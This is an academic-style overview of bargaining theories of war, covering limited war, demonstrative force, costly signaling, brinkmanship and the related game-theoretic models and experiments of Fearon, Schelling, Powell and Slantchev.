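# Limited War and Demonstrative Force as Signals During Conflict

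## War as bargaining, and what limited war means

A limited war is a war in which at least one side deliberately uses less force or pursues smaller aims than it could. A government may hold back because the objective is not worth a greater effort, or because it fears how the enemy or its allies would respond. It may also hold back to send the enemy a message. By striking one air base and sparing the next, it can try to show how much it cares about the dispute, what further damage it could do, and where it is willing to stop. Demonstrative force is force that a government uses mainly to send such a message. Both ideas rest on a view of war as a kind of bargaining, in which the two sides keep negotiating, through words or acts of force, while they fight. This is called intrawar bargaining.

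Scholars adopted this view as a shared starting point fairly recently. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, contrast it with an older and more intuitive picture in which states fight for victory. They write that since the mid-1990s the field has moved towards treating war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than agreements they might have reached without fighting.

### The bargaining range

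Fearon (1995) gave the bargaining model its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose lives and money in a war. They could avoid those losses by agreeing at the start to whatever terms the war would end on, yet they sometimes fight anyway. Saying that each government expected to gain more than it would lose therefore explains little, because it leaves out what kept them from reaching that agreement.

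Suppose that A and B dispute a province worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A takes the whole province with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both sides. The width of that range, 20, equals their combined cost of fighting.

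In general, with the prize set at 1, A wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. Any settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B is better for both sides than war, and Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists under modest assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, leaders must not be risk-seeking, and the prize must be divisible. Fearon points out that when a prize such as a throne cannot be split, states can usually add money or concessions on another issue. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

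Fearon measures a side's costs of war relative to what it would gain, so a government that cares intensely about the province has a small c even if it expects heavy casualties. The model therefore includes resolve, which is the cost or risk that a side will bear to get what it wants. Usually only that side knows how much resolve it has.

### Why the two sides can miss it

Let A be unsure of B's resolve. B's cost of war may be 10, as before, or it may be only 2, because B cares more about the province than A can see. A resolute B expects 38 from fighting and will let A have no more than 62. A must choose between a safe demand of 62, which either kind of B accepts, and a greedy demand of 70, which only the irresolute B accepts. (Assume that a side which is exactly indifferent settles.)

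| A demands | If B's cost is 10 | If B's cost is 2 | A's average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | B accepts, A gets 62 | B accepts, A gets 62 | 62 |
| 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | B fights, A expects 50 | 60 |

If A thinks B is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute, A makes the safer demand. Once A puts the chance that B is irresolute above 60 percent, the greedy demand gives A a better result on average. A will then make it, knowing that it may lead two rational sides into a war that neither wants.

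The resolute B cannot convince A just by saying that it is resolute, because the irresolute B would say the same. The irresolute B gains 8 if A believes it (38 instead of 30), and A knows that. Fearon emphasizes this combination of private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Ignorance alone cannot explain a war between rational states, because they could talk to each other.

The same problem arises over military strength. Suppose B has a secret weapon or plan and therefore puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, while A still puts A's chance at 0.6. B will then demand at least 55 and A at least 50, for a total of 105 when only 100 is available. B could resolve the disagreement by revealing the plan, but the plan may no longer work once A knows about it.

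Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and he likened explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. The table supports his argument, because the same greedy demand, made with the same beliefs, leads to peace with one B and war with the other.

A second obstacle, which Fearon calls a commitment problem, can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. Suppose both know that A's chance of victory will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. After the shift, A can expect 80 from fighting, so B can get at most 20 in any later settlement, while B can expect 30 from fighting now. A would promise B a permanent 35 to avoid war, but no court or police force will hold A to that promise once it is stronger. If the shift is near enough, B attacks. Leventoğlu and Slantchev begin from this situation, in which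 a powerful state faces a rising opponent and must choose between a costly preventive war and waiting. In his lecture *Causes of War* (2005), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev lists two further obstacles: prizes that cannot be divided, and the costs of peace, such as the expense of deterring an enemy year after year.

The difference between the two main obstacles matters for signaling because a strike that reveals B's resolve can correct A's mistake about B but cannot make A's promise for next year enforceable. If commitment problems caused most wars, demonstrative force could help settle few of them. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, observed that in a pure commitment problem the fighting can stop only when one side defeats the other or when something from outside, such as a third party's intervention, makes agreements enforceable. Yet most wars between states end in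 a negotiated settlement (about 65 percent, according to Sanchez-Pages). New information may have produced those settlements, though the figure does not show that it did, since a war may have several causes at once.

### Coercion and brute force

The idea that a side can bargain through violence owes most to Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", because what one side can get depends on what the other decides to do. He thought the two sides' interests would be completely opposed only in a war of extermination. In any other war, both sides want to avoid outcomes that ruin them both. He compared war to a strike. Employees who win a strike do not bankrupt their employer, and the most successful strike may be one that never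 takes place.

In his later book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A side using brute force takes or destroys what it wants, regardless of what the enemy thinks. A side using coercion threatens further harm so that the enemy will choose to give way. His example, which Military Strategy Magazine recounts in an essay on his theories, came from the American campaigns against the Comanches. Soldiers who hunted the Comanches down to exterminate them used brute force, while soldiers who raided some villages to make the others behave used coercion. The suffering might have looked much the same, but only the raids were meant to influence the Comanches' decisions.

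Coercion therefore depends on the enemy's cooperation, however unwilling, and on harm that has not happened yet. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, explains this with Schelling's example of kidnappers, who have nothing left to trade if they kill their hostage. The threat must also come with a promise to withhold the harm if the enemy complies, because an enemy who expects to be bombed either way has no reason to comply.

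Schelling further divided coercion by what the coercer wants. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence, a word he coined, is a threat meant to make the adversary do something, such as withdraw an army or stop an attack already under way. A deterrer usually punishes if the adversary acts, while a compeller often punishes until the adversary complies. Biddle found that American joint doctrine used different terms, "annihilation" and "erosion," for roughly what Schelling called brute force and coercion, and that an unpublished revision used "compellence" for brute force, reversing Schelling's meaning.

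The essay in *Military Strategy Magazine* objects that Schelling left out passion, and with it the opponent who will make any sacrifice. It quotes his later remark that the Americans had hoped to convince the Viet Cong by tolerating more pain, "but they weren't rational". The bargaining model handles this opponent better than Schelling's remark does, because it can treat a willingness to bear almost anything as extreme resolve, with c close to zero. Biddle's account of the same war doesn't need irrationality either. In his account, the North Vietnamese instead made victory require more sacrifice than the Americans would accept. The objection is stronger against signaling, because a blow intended as a message works only if the enemy tries to interpret it, whereas a bargaining range exists whether or not anyone thinks in terms of bargains.

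### What makes a war limited

A side can limit a war in four main ways. It can limit its aims, seeking a border district or a policy change rather than the overthrow of a government. It can limit its means, most obviously by not using nuclear weapons. It can limit its targets, hitting radar stations but no cities. And it can limit the place, refusing to fight beyond some border. A war can stay within one kind of limit while exceeding another, and a limited war can still be enormous. The Korean War killed millions of people, even though the United States did not use its atomic bombs.

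Because the limits must be deliberate, a weak side that fights with everything it has is not waging a limited war, and its enemy learns nothing about its intentions from the small scale of its attacks. A war can also be limited for only one side. A coercer may regard the stakes as limited while its target does not, as was the case with Hanoi in the 1960s. Biddle traces several American failures to overlooking this difference.

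The idea predates the theory. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, treated war as an instrument of policy, so the political aim should govern the scale of the effort. He distinguished wars to overthrow an enemy from wars to seize some of its frontier territory. He also saw that a weaker state with no prospect of victory could still gain by giving a stronger one "doubts about the future". Nuclear weapons made the subject urgent, and in the 1950s two American strategists, Robert Osgood and Bernard Brodie, asked how a state could still use force for political ends when unrestrained war might destroy it. Osgood emphasized aims, arguing that belligerents should fight for concrete objectives that do not require their utmost effort and that a negotiated peace can settle. Brodie emphasized restraint in the means, above all in the use of nuclear weapons.

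Schelling joined them in 1957 with an article, "Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War". He had sent an advance copy to Brodie, who was unimpressed and replied that he had dealt with many of the same issues several years earlier. Osgood and Brodie saw restraint chiefly as a means of keeping war useful and survivable. Schelling added the idea that the manoeuvres of limited war are themselves a bargaining process, in which a side can make an offer by evacuating a position as well as by sending a note. In his account, the sides bargain over the conduct of the war, including which weapons they use and who takes part, as well as the terms on which it ends.

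### Two ways in which fighting informs

Fearon's model treats war as a single gamble that settles the dispute. In a later group of models, the sides fight a battle, learn from it, make offers, and fight again if they cannot agree. R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that fighting reveals information that talk cannot. Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, modelled war as a costly process in which each side runs a continuing risk of military collapse and one side may be unsure of either the other's strength or its costs. In these models, the uninformed side typically starts with a low offer and raises it. Weak opponents settle early, so an opponent that keeps refusing shows that it is stronger.

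Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, distinguished two sources from which a side can learn. The first is the battlefield. Suppose A thinks its enemy B is equally likely to be weak, in which case A wins each battle with probability 0.6, or strong, in which case A wins with probability 0.4. If A wins four of the first five battles, it should raise its estimate of the chance that B is weak from 50 to 77 percent. A weak B cannot easily hide its weakness, because it cannot keep winning battles to look strong. But the evidence is noisy, and in this example there is still a 23 percent chance that B is strong.

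The other source is what B chooses to do, which in Slantchev's model means the offers it makes and rejects. B controls these and can use them to mislead, but they can still reveal more than the battles do. In the equilibrium he described, A opens with an offer that only a weak B would accept. A moderately strong B counters with terms that A can accept, while a very strong B counters with terms it knows A will reject, then fights another round to prove its strength. The details deserve some caution because Slantchev (2006), in a correction to the article, reported a mistake in how the proof calculated A's belief. The broader argument is that willingness to use force and suffer the resulting losses separates the strong from the weak, since force does not convince by itself. On this account, a war can end well before anyone is sure who would win it, once both sides agree on how likely the various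 outcomes are.

This learning can be slow, even when governments can exchange messages every day. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, showed that when military capability is secret, wars in their model can last quite a long time for reasonable parameter values, however often the sides make offers. In ordinary haggling between a buyer and a seller, by contrast, frequent offers tend to bring a quick agreement.

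In Slantchev's model, the sides fight one battle per round and cannot choose its size. Real governments choose how hard to fight, and limited war depends on this choice. Like making or refusing an offer, it is something a side controls and can use to deceive. It also makes battlefield results harder to interpret, because an army cannot fake strength for long but can fake weakness at any time by leaving its best units at home. An enemy who sees a small strike has to decide whether the attacker is holding back a lot of force, has little more to send, or does not care enough to send more.

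Governments seem to worry most that the enemy will read their actions as weakness. Mastro and Siegel (2023) distinguish resolve from resilience, the practical ability to keep a war going, which a determined state may still lack. In their model, a state that opens negotiations makes its enemy more likely to think that it lacks resilience and that escalating against it would be worthwhile. They find that the historical record fits. Some theorists have described states that feign weakness to lull an opponent, but states appear mainly concerned that the enemy will respond to a sign of weakness by attacking harder. A restrained strike carries the same risk, while a forceful one may be copied by a bluffer. If a raid reduces B's payoff by only 1, and convincing A of B's resolve raises it by 8, an irresolute B will launch the raid as readily as a resolute one, and A will learn nothing about B's resolve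 from it.

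## When a limited strike is a credible signal

A strike is a credible signal of resolve only if it carries greater losses or risks than an irresolute government would accept to be believed. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces this idea, known as costly signaling, to the economist Michael Spence. In 1973 Spence showed how able workers could prove their ability through education, even if it did not make them more productive, because less able workers would find it too costly to copy them.

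### A strike that bluffers would not copy

Suppose A strikes one of B's bases during a dispute over a prize. B doesn't know whether A is resolute and values the prize at 10, or irresolute and values it at 4. A wants B to concede half the prize, which is worth 5 to a resolute A and 2 to an irresolute one. Assume for the moment that B concedes this half if it sees the strike and gives nothing otherwise.

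| Cost of the strike to A | Net gain if A is resolute | Net gain if A is irresolute | Who strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Both |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | Only a resolute A |
| 6 | −1 | −4 | Neither |

Game theorists call the two versions of A its types. A strike that costs 3 separates the types, because 3 lies between 2 and 5, so B can conclude that A is resolute. At a cost of 1 the types pool, meaning they behave alike, and B should not change its opinion of A. A resolute A would prefer to prove its resolve at the lowest cost that works, which here is just over 2.

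B would not keep reliably conceding to a strike that bluffers are also willing to make. Suppose B loses 5 by conceding and 8 in a war with a resolute A, while an irresolute A would drop the matter if B refused. B should then concede only if it puts the chance that A is resolute at 62.5 percent or more (5 divided by 8). If B starts at 50 percent and the only available strike is the one that lowers A's payoff by 1, the game settles into a mixed equilibrium. A resolute A always strikes and an irresolute A strikes 60 percent of the time, which raises B's estimate after a strike to exactly 62.5 percent, and B concedes half of the time. The strike is therefore slightly informative, but many strikes are still bluffs and A cannot count on a concession.

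Nothing in the table depends on how much damage B suffers. If A destroys a fuel depot with a missile it can easily spare, and expects no reply, B learns that A can hit depots, but an irresolute A might have done the same. If A instead sends crewed aircraft through heavy air defences to crater an empty runway, B loses almost nothing but has better evidence that A cares. Damage to B matters for this purpose when it increases A's own losses, for example by provoking retaliation that A must endure. These losses must be net of any gains, so a leader who becomes more popular at home by bombing someone may suffer no net loss, however expensive the bombs. The loss can also be a risk of disaster that A shares with B, as in brinkmanship.

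### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by incurring them at the outset, whatever happens next, or tie hands by making it costly to back down later. Fearon's main example of tying hands is a public threat that creates audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for failing to carry out a threat.

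A sunk cost can show B what A already wanted, but unlike a pledge, it does not change what A does if B refuses. Suppose that A would win a war half of the time and that fighting would reduce its payoff by 4. War is then worth 1 to a resolute A (0.5 × 10 − 4) and −2 to an irresolute A (0.5 × 4 − 4), while backing down is worth 0 to either. If an irresolute A has already sunk 3 on a strike, it is 3 worse off whether it fights or backs down, so it still backs down. If it has instead made a public pledge with a penalty of 3 for breaking it, backing down is worth −3 and war is worth −2, so it fights.

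If a resolute A ties its hands and B gives way, A keeps the whole 5, compared with 2 after an expensive strike. But Quek notes that in Fearon's analysis, tying hands carries a greater risk of war.

A limited strike by A usually sinks costs and ties A's hands, each to some extent. The missiles, the lost aircraft and the anger of allies are sunk costs. The strike ties A's hands if A's leaders stake their reputations on getting a concession, or if it leaves A better placed to fight on. A raid on empty desert mostly sinks costs, while a raid that destroys radar stations also makes the next raid safer, and so makes a threat of more raids easier to believe.

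Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, built a model around this double effect. He criticized earlier theorists for treating mobilization as an expense and overlooking that armies mobilize in order to win. In his model, a defender holds some territory and decides how much force to mobilize. A challenger can then mobilize too, but the defender doesn't know how much the challenger values the territory. The defender then gives way or resists, and if it resists, the challenger must attack or back down. The defender can also attack first, but in the version described here it never wants to. Each side pays for its forces whatever happens, and its chance of victory depends on how much each has mobilized.

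Slantchev worked through two cases in which the challenger's valuation of the territory is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the defender's is fixed at 0.6. In the first, war would do the challenger substantial harm, set at 0.35. The defender mobilizes only 0.07. Every challenger who values the territory at 0.33 or more then mobilizes 0.33, and the defender gives it up without a fight. About 13 percent of these challengers are bluffing and would back down if the defender resisted. The defender doesn't resist, because the other 87 percent would fight and because the challenger's mobilization has worsened the defender's prospects in a war. Nobody bluffs in Fearon's models of the two pure mechanisms. Bluffing is possible here because resolute challengers are willing to mobilize only so much, and some bluffers are willing to mobilize the same amount.

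In the second case, war would cost the challenger only 0.01, and the defender mobilizes 0.25. Challengers with valuations below 0.36 stay out. Those at 0.55 or above mobilize 0.50, and the defender yields. Those in between mobilize enough to fight efficiently but too little to make the defender yield, and all of them end up at war. If a challenger mobilizes, the chance of war is 30 percent.

That result counts against the hope that a modest use of force will settle a dispute, since the smaller military efforts lead to war and the larger one secures peace. It applies only loosely to strikes, because a strike can cause destruction and provoke retaliation, whereas Slantchev's challengers mobilize before any fighting and do neither.

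### Small strikes and something left to lose

Robert Powell's work on nuclear strategy gives a more favourable account of small strikes. If two states can destroy each other, neither can easily convince the other that it would start an all-out exchange over a limited dispute. Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (1989) therefore models states that inflict limited damage to make a threat of further punishment more credible. It treats these strikes as part of a bargaining process in which the sides take turns and information is incomplete.

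A limited strike gives the target a reason for restraint only if the target still has something to lose. Suppose that B has five cities and A destroys one. If B replied with everything it had, it would expect to lose the other four, so it has a reason to limit its reply or concede. If A had destroyed all five, B would have no such reason. Powell (1990), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, identifies this as the crucial difference between a limited and an unlimited sanction. A's threat to destroy a second city is also more believable than a threat to destroy all five at once, because carrying out the smaller threat is less likely to provoke B into destroying A.

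Powell found that in the model's equilibria, states prefer smaller, less destructive options. They also want options for hitting the adversary's weapons, even if these options cannot limit the damage the adversary can do. He argued in the book that limited retaliation and brinkmanship are fundamentally similar, although they look like different strategies.

A bluffer can also copy a small strike, which seems to contradict the first table. A series of small strikes can partly solve this problem. In the earlier example, each strike reduces A's payoff by 1. If B holds out until the third strike, an irresolute A that looks ahead won't begin, because it would lose 3 in total for a concession worth 2. A resolute A will, because the concession is worth 5 to it. But if only a resolute A would begin, B should concede after the first strike, which gives an irresolute A a reason to begin too. B therefore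 can't rely on the first strike to separate resolute from irresolute types cleanly. It has to see whether A continues, and each round in which some bluffers give up should make B more confident that an A that continues is resolute.

However, bluffers may keep striking when they should give up. An irresolute A that has already struck twice would lose only 1 more by striking again, and a concession is worth 2. If it expects B to yield next time, it will strike again, and it may reason the same way after the next refusal. Smaller options also reduce what a state loses by starting an exchange, so making a threat easier to carry out can make it more likely that a state will have to carry it out.

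### Why a strong side may hide its strength

All of this assumes that a resolute or powerful side wants its enemy to know that it is. China apparently did not want this in the autumn of 1950, when it secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea as UN forces advanced there. The soldiers marched over mountain roads, under orders to stand still if an aircraft appeared. In late November, the American Far East Command thought that about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack defeated it. Schelling found the secrecy hard to explain, because an early, open show of force might have stopped the UN advance without a second war.

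Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, adds a decision that most bargaining models leave out. If state B rejects state A's demand, B can still choose how hard to prepare before the fighting starts. If A is strong, it wants B to recognize this during the negotiations but to underestimate it when preparing to fight, and it cannot have both.

An example that meets the conditions of his model shows the trade-off. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war lowers each side's payoff by 5. A strong A wins with probability 0.9 if B is unprepared and 0.7 if B is prepared. For a weak A, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28. Preparing lowers B's payoff by 8 but raises its expected winnings by 20 against a strong A and by 2 against a weak one, so B prepares only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above one in three.

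Suppose B starts at 50 percent. In one equilibrium, a weak A always demands 55, while a strong A demands 83 half of the time and 55 the other half. B rejects the demand for 83 about 72 percent of the time, and fights prepared. It rejects the demand for 55 half of the time, and fights unprepared. Both demands are worth 70 on average to a strong A. If it demands 55 instead of 83, it gets 28 less when B accepts, but has a 90 percent chance of victory instead of 70 percent when B refuses.

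B therefore cannot treat the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness. A successful signal can also hurt the side that sends it. If a limited strike convinces B that more will follow, B may disperse its aircraft and call up its reserves. Slantchev points out that a side can lose capability by gaining credibility in this way. In his model, a strong A feigns weakness less often when surprise gives it a greater advantage over an unprepared B, because B then has more to lose and prepares on slighter suspicion.

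The Korean case illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it, since historians disagree about what China wanted. Some think its threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others think China was looking for a fight. Slantchev disputes both accounts. If Mastro and Siegel are right that governments mainly fear looking weak, feigning weakness is probably uncommon.

### Resolve and restraint in the same strike

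B must judge whether A will stop if B complies, as well as whether A will go further if B refuses. The need to judge whether A will stop creates the central difficulty for limited force as a signal.

1. B will concede only if it expects refusal to be worse, so it must believe that A is ready to escalate.
2. B will concede only if it expects to be spared afterwards, so it must also believe that A will stop.
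3. The first belief grows with the price that A pays, with the firmness of A's commitment, and with any advantage that A gains for a longer war.
4. The second belief grows with the force that A leaves unused, and it shrinks if A would profit from carrying on.
5. A single strike affects both beliefs. If A destroys B's radars, its threat is easier to believe, but it could also continue more cheaply after B had conceded. If A spares the radars, its promise to stop is easier to believe, but an irresolute A could afford the same raid.

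A will therefore often have to weaken either B's belief that it is resolute or B's belief that it will stop in order to strengthen the other. The problem remains even if the strike brings no military advantage, because a government with unlimited aims is usually resolute as well. Suppose that B sees a 50 percent chance that A is irresolute, a 40 percent chance that A is resolute but would settle for half of the prize, and a 10 percent chance that A wants everything and would demand more after any concession. A strike that lowers A's payoff by 3 rules out only the irresolute A. After seeing it, B should put the chance that A would settle for half at 80 percent and the chance that A wants everything at 20 percent, double what it was before the strike.

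Coercion by even a very strong state can fail if the target fears later demands. The model in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) includes the harm to a state's reputation from appeasing an aggressor. A challenger can compensate for this harm with a side payment or a smaller demand, but only if it knows how large the harm is. The article argues that militarily strong challengers are more likely to underestimate it, and illustrates this with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. On this argument, Finland could have believed every Soviet threat and still had a reason to refuse the Soviet demands.

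The two messages are compatible, though, because one concerns what A will do if B refuses and the other what A will do if B complies. A single public statement can commit A to both. A leader who says exactly what would end the strikes may be embarrassed to stop without that concession or to continue after getting it. A can also signal resolve through sacrifices that don't improve its military position, as with the raid on the empty runway.

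As with resolve, restraint is a credible signal only if an A with unlimited aims would lose too much by imitating it. Such an A loses very little by sparing a target it could destroy just as easily next week. It loses much more by giving up a chance it will not get again, such as catching B's air force on the ground, so this kind of restraint should persuade B more.

### What experiments have found

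Researchers have tested parts of this theory by having people read about threats or play games involving them. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran two games with real incentives, one over the internet and one in a laboratory with participants from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As the theory predicts, players randomly given high resolve were more likely to sink costs. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had sunk costs. Quek had set the cost at a level that should have separated high-resolve senders from low-resolve ones, so the receivers ignored evidence they could have used. Even a free threat deterred 51 percent of those who received one in the internet game and 56 percent in the laboratory.

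In his later study, Quek argued that Fearon's two mechanisms are two of four. He classified costs by whether the sender bears them now or later, and by whether they depend on the sender carrying out its threat. This adds installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, and reducible costs, which the sender bears now but partly recovers by following through. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo. The evacuation was costly at the time but would have made a war less costly.

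Quek tested all four with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| How X pays | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
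| Sunk: already paid and never recovered | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: paid only if X does not follow through | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installments: paid over time whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: already paid, recovered if X follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and tightly tied hands made the threat more believable than a costless threat, while the effect of high installment costs was too small to distinguish from chance. At low cost, none of these three mechanisms made the threat more believable, and ratings dipped slightly, though chance could explain the dips. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve, because the receiver can see that the sender chose not to accept a higher cost. Receivers might draw the same inference from a visibly small strike.

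Reducible costs were the exception, since even the low cost raised the rating by almost a full point. Many limited strikes involve a cost of this kind, because a side that destroys air defences today has already done part of the work of a longer campaign. If receivers find such costs especially convincing as signs of resolve, they have equally good reason to doubt that the sender will stop.

The rows are harder to compare than the columns. At a cost of 0, all four descriptions amount to the same threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in any of the first three rows, so the wording must have strongly affected the ratings.

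Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked whether people in a threatened country recognize that a foreign leader would lose support at home by not carrying out a threat. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a story about a country in dispute with the United States over an American base. In one version its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In the other the leader made no threat. Participants thought the foreign public would approve of its leader less after the empty threat, by 28.6 percentage points. They also thought an attack more likely after a threat than without one, by 21.8 points if the country was a democracy and 23.7 if it was a dictatorship. The difference between those two increases is well within chance.

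The first finding supports a premise of Fearon's theory that some historians doubt. Takei and colleagues mention evidence that Khrushchev paid little attention to Kennedy's domestic politics during the missile crisis. The second finding is weaker evidence because they compared a threat with silence, so some of the increase may come from the threat itself rather than from audience costs.

None of these experiments tested restraint. The nearest evidence comes from *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2021), in which a representative sample of the American public judged another state's military moves. Participants took the mobilization of even a small part of its army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Members of the public reading a short description are in a very different position from a wartime cabinet, and withdrawing troops in peacetime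 differs from holding back during a war. But if governments judge force in the same way, an attacker will need much stronger evidence to show that it will stop than to show that it will continue.

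## Coercion by shared risk

An attacker can lose aircraft, missiles or reputation in a strike. The strike can also expose both sides to a disaster that neither wants. A government engages in brinkmanship when it pressures its opponent by raising this risk, which neither side fully controls.

Schelling developed the idea for two states that can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, and so cannot credibly threaten an all-out attack over a limited dispute. Either state can still make what he called a "threat that leaves something to chance" by starting or continuing a confrontation that may escalate out of control. The opponent can end the danger by giving way. Schelling compared the two states to climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Since neither can credibly threaten to jump, one may dance about on the loose gravel until the other agrees to his terms.

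A threat of deliberate attack works only if B believes that A would carry it out. In brinkmanship, B needs to believe only that the situation is dangerous and that A will stay in it. A shares that danger from the start. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, lists several ways in which a conventional war could turn nuclear without either government planning it. A warning system may give a false alarm of a missile attack, or soldiers may misread a map. An army may bomb its enemy's communications and unintentionally cut the enemy off from its nuclear forces, making it fear losing them.

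Schelling concluded that raising the risk of a larger war is a main consequence of limited war, and possibly a main purpose of fighting one. On this view, a garrison too small to stop an invasion can still deter one, because nobody could be sure of containing the war that an attack on it would start.

### How much risk a side will run

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defined a state's resolve in such a crisis as the highest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Let v be the value of prevailing, D the cost of disaster and r the chance of disaster, and let giving way be worth 0. If A expects B to yield once the danger has passed, holding on is worth, on average,

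(1 − r)v − rD.

This falls to 0 when r = v/(v + D), so that is the highest risk A will accept. With D at 90, A accepts a risk of up to 10 percent if it values the prize at 10, but only about 5.3 percent if it values the prize at 5. If A holds on at 7 percent, B can rule out the lower value. A shared risk can separate the two types, as an expensive strike can, but A loses nothing if the disaster doesn't happen.

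Powell's own formula includes the loss from submitting, s, which raises the limit to (v + s)/(v + D). An A that values winning at 5 and would lose 5 by submitting accepts a risk of up to 10.5 percent. This may be why a side defending something it already holds will often run more risk than the side that wants to take it.

Both sides usually stop well short of these limits. In Powell's model, the risk rises as long as the crisis lasts, and each side decides when to quit without knowing the other's resolve. He likened this to an auction in which the higher bidder wins the prize but both bidders pay what the loser bid. A bidder that knows it will lose stays out, so no crisis occurs if both sides know which is more resolute. If they don't know, holding on a little longer only somewhat raises the chance that the other will quit. In one example, each side thinks there is a 50 percent chance that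 the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

This model predicts that leaders will be cautious, although some critics have treated such caution as evidence against brinkmanship. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who thought the theory implied an eagerness to run risks. But Trachtenberg also found that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed nuclear war could come without anyone coldly deciding to start it. They accepted some risk of this and deliberately used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

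### If more force brings more risk

Military strength does not affect the outcome of that auction, because the two sides only wait to see who quits. A government planning a limited attack must also decide how much force to use. A larger force is more likely to win but may also be more likely to set off a nuclear war. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell, 2015) added this trade-off to the theory.

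Suppose that A values the prize at 10, that it would lose 90 in a nuclear exchange, and that B will fight. Leaving aside the ordinary losses from fighting, A's best choice depends on how steeply the nuclear risk rises with the size of its force.

| A's force | Chance of winning if the war stays limited | Stable balance: risk, A's average payoff | Less stable: risk, A's average payoff | Unstable: risk, A's average payoff |
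|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.25%, 2.8 | 1%, 2.1 | 2%, 1.1 |
| Medium | 60% | 0.75%, 5.3 | 3%, 3.1 | 6%, 0.2 |
| Large | 80% | 2%, 6.0 | 8%, 0.2 | 16%, −7.7 |

A does best with the large force if the balance is stable, the medium force if it is less stable, and the small force if it is unstable.

In Powell's model, B, the defender, can also raise the nuclear risk during the fight without changing its own chance of winning. Suppose that, in the middle case, B could push the risk up to 10 percent against a medium force but only to 2 percent against a small one. With the medium force, A has a 60 percent chance of victory and will tolerate a risk of about 6 percent, so B can drive A out if it is willing to go to 10 percent. With the small force, A will tolerate about 3 percent, which is more than the 2 percent B can create. A should then send the small force, even though it is half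 as likely to win.

Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to be the more resolute side. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power*, a lecture on an earlier version of the model, Powell (2012) added that if neither side knows which of them is more resolute, the challenger may use a great deal of force and both may run a high risk.

Powell's model also refines the stability–instability paradox, an older idea that usually holds that a more stable nuclear balance makes conventional war more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015) tested this with a new dataset of nuclear capabilities and found strong evidence linking several measures of nuclear stability to a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. In Powell's model, a less stable balance makes intense conflict less likely but lower-level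 conflict more likely. If he is right, counting skirmishes and major battles together could hide two opposite effects.

### If more force shortens the war

Powell assumed that additional force always raises the nuclear risk. Schram instead made the risk depend on how long the fighting lasts, since a longer war gives accidents more chances to happen. In his model, a defender first decides how heavily to arm, which determines p, its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender gives way or fights. During a war, a nuclear exchange may occur at any moment at a constant rate n. The war ends conventionally at the rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a constant, so lopsided wars end sooner than even ones. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

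n / (n + α/(p(1 − p))).

When n is 0.05 and α is 1, that chance is about 1.2 percent in an even fight and less than 0.5 percent if one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. A weak defender therefore makes a war more dangerous by arming until it equals its opponent, but safer by arming well beyond that point.

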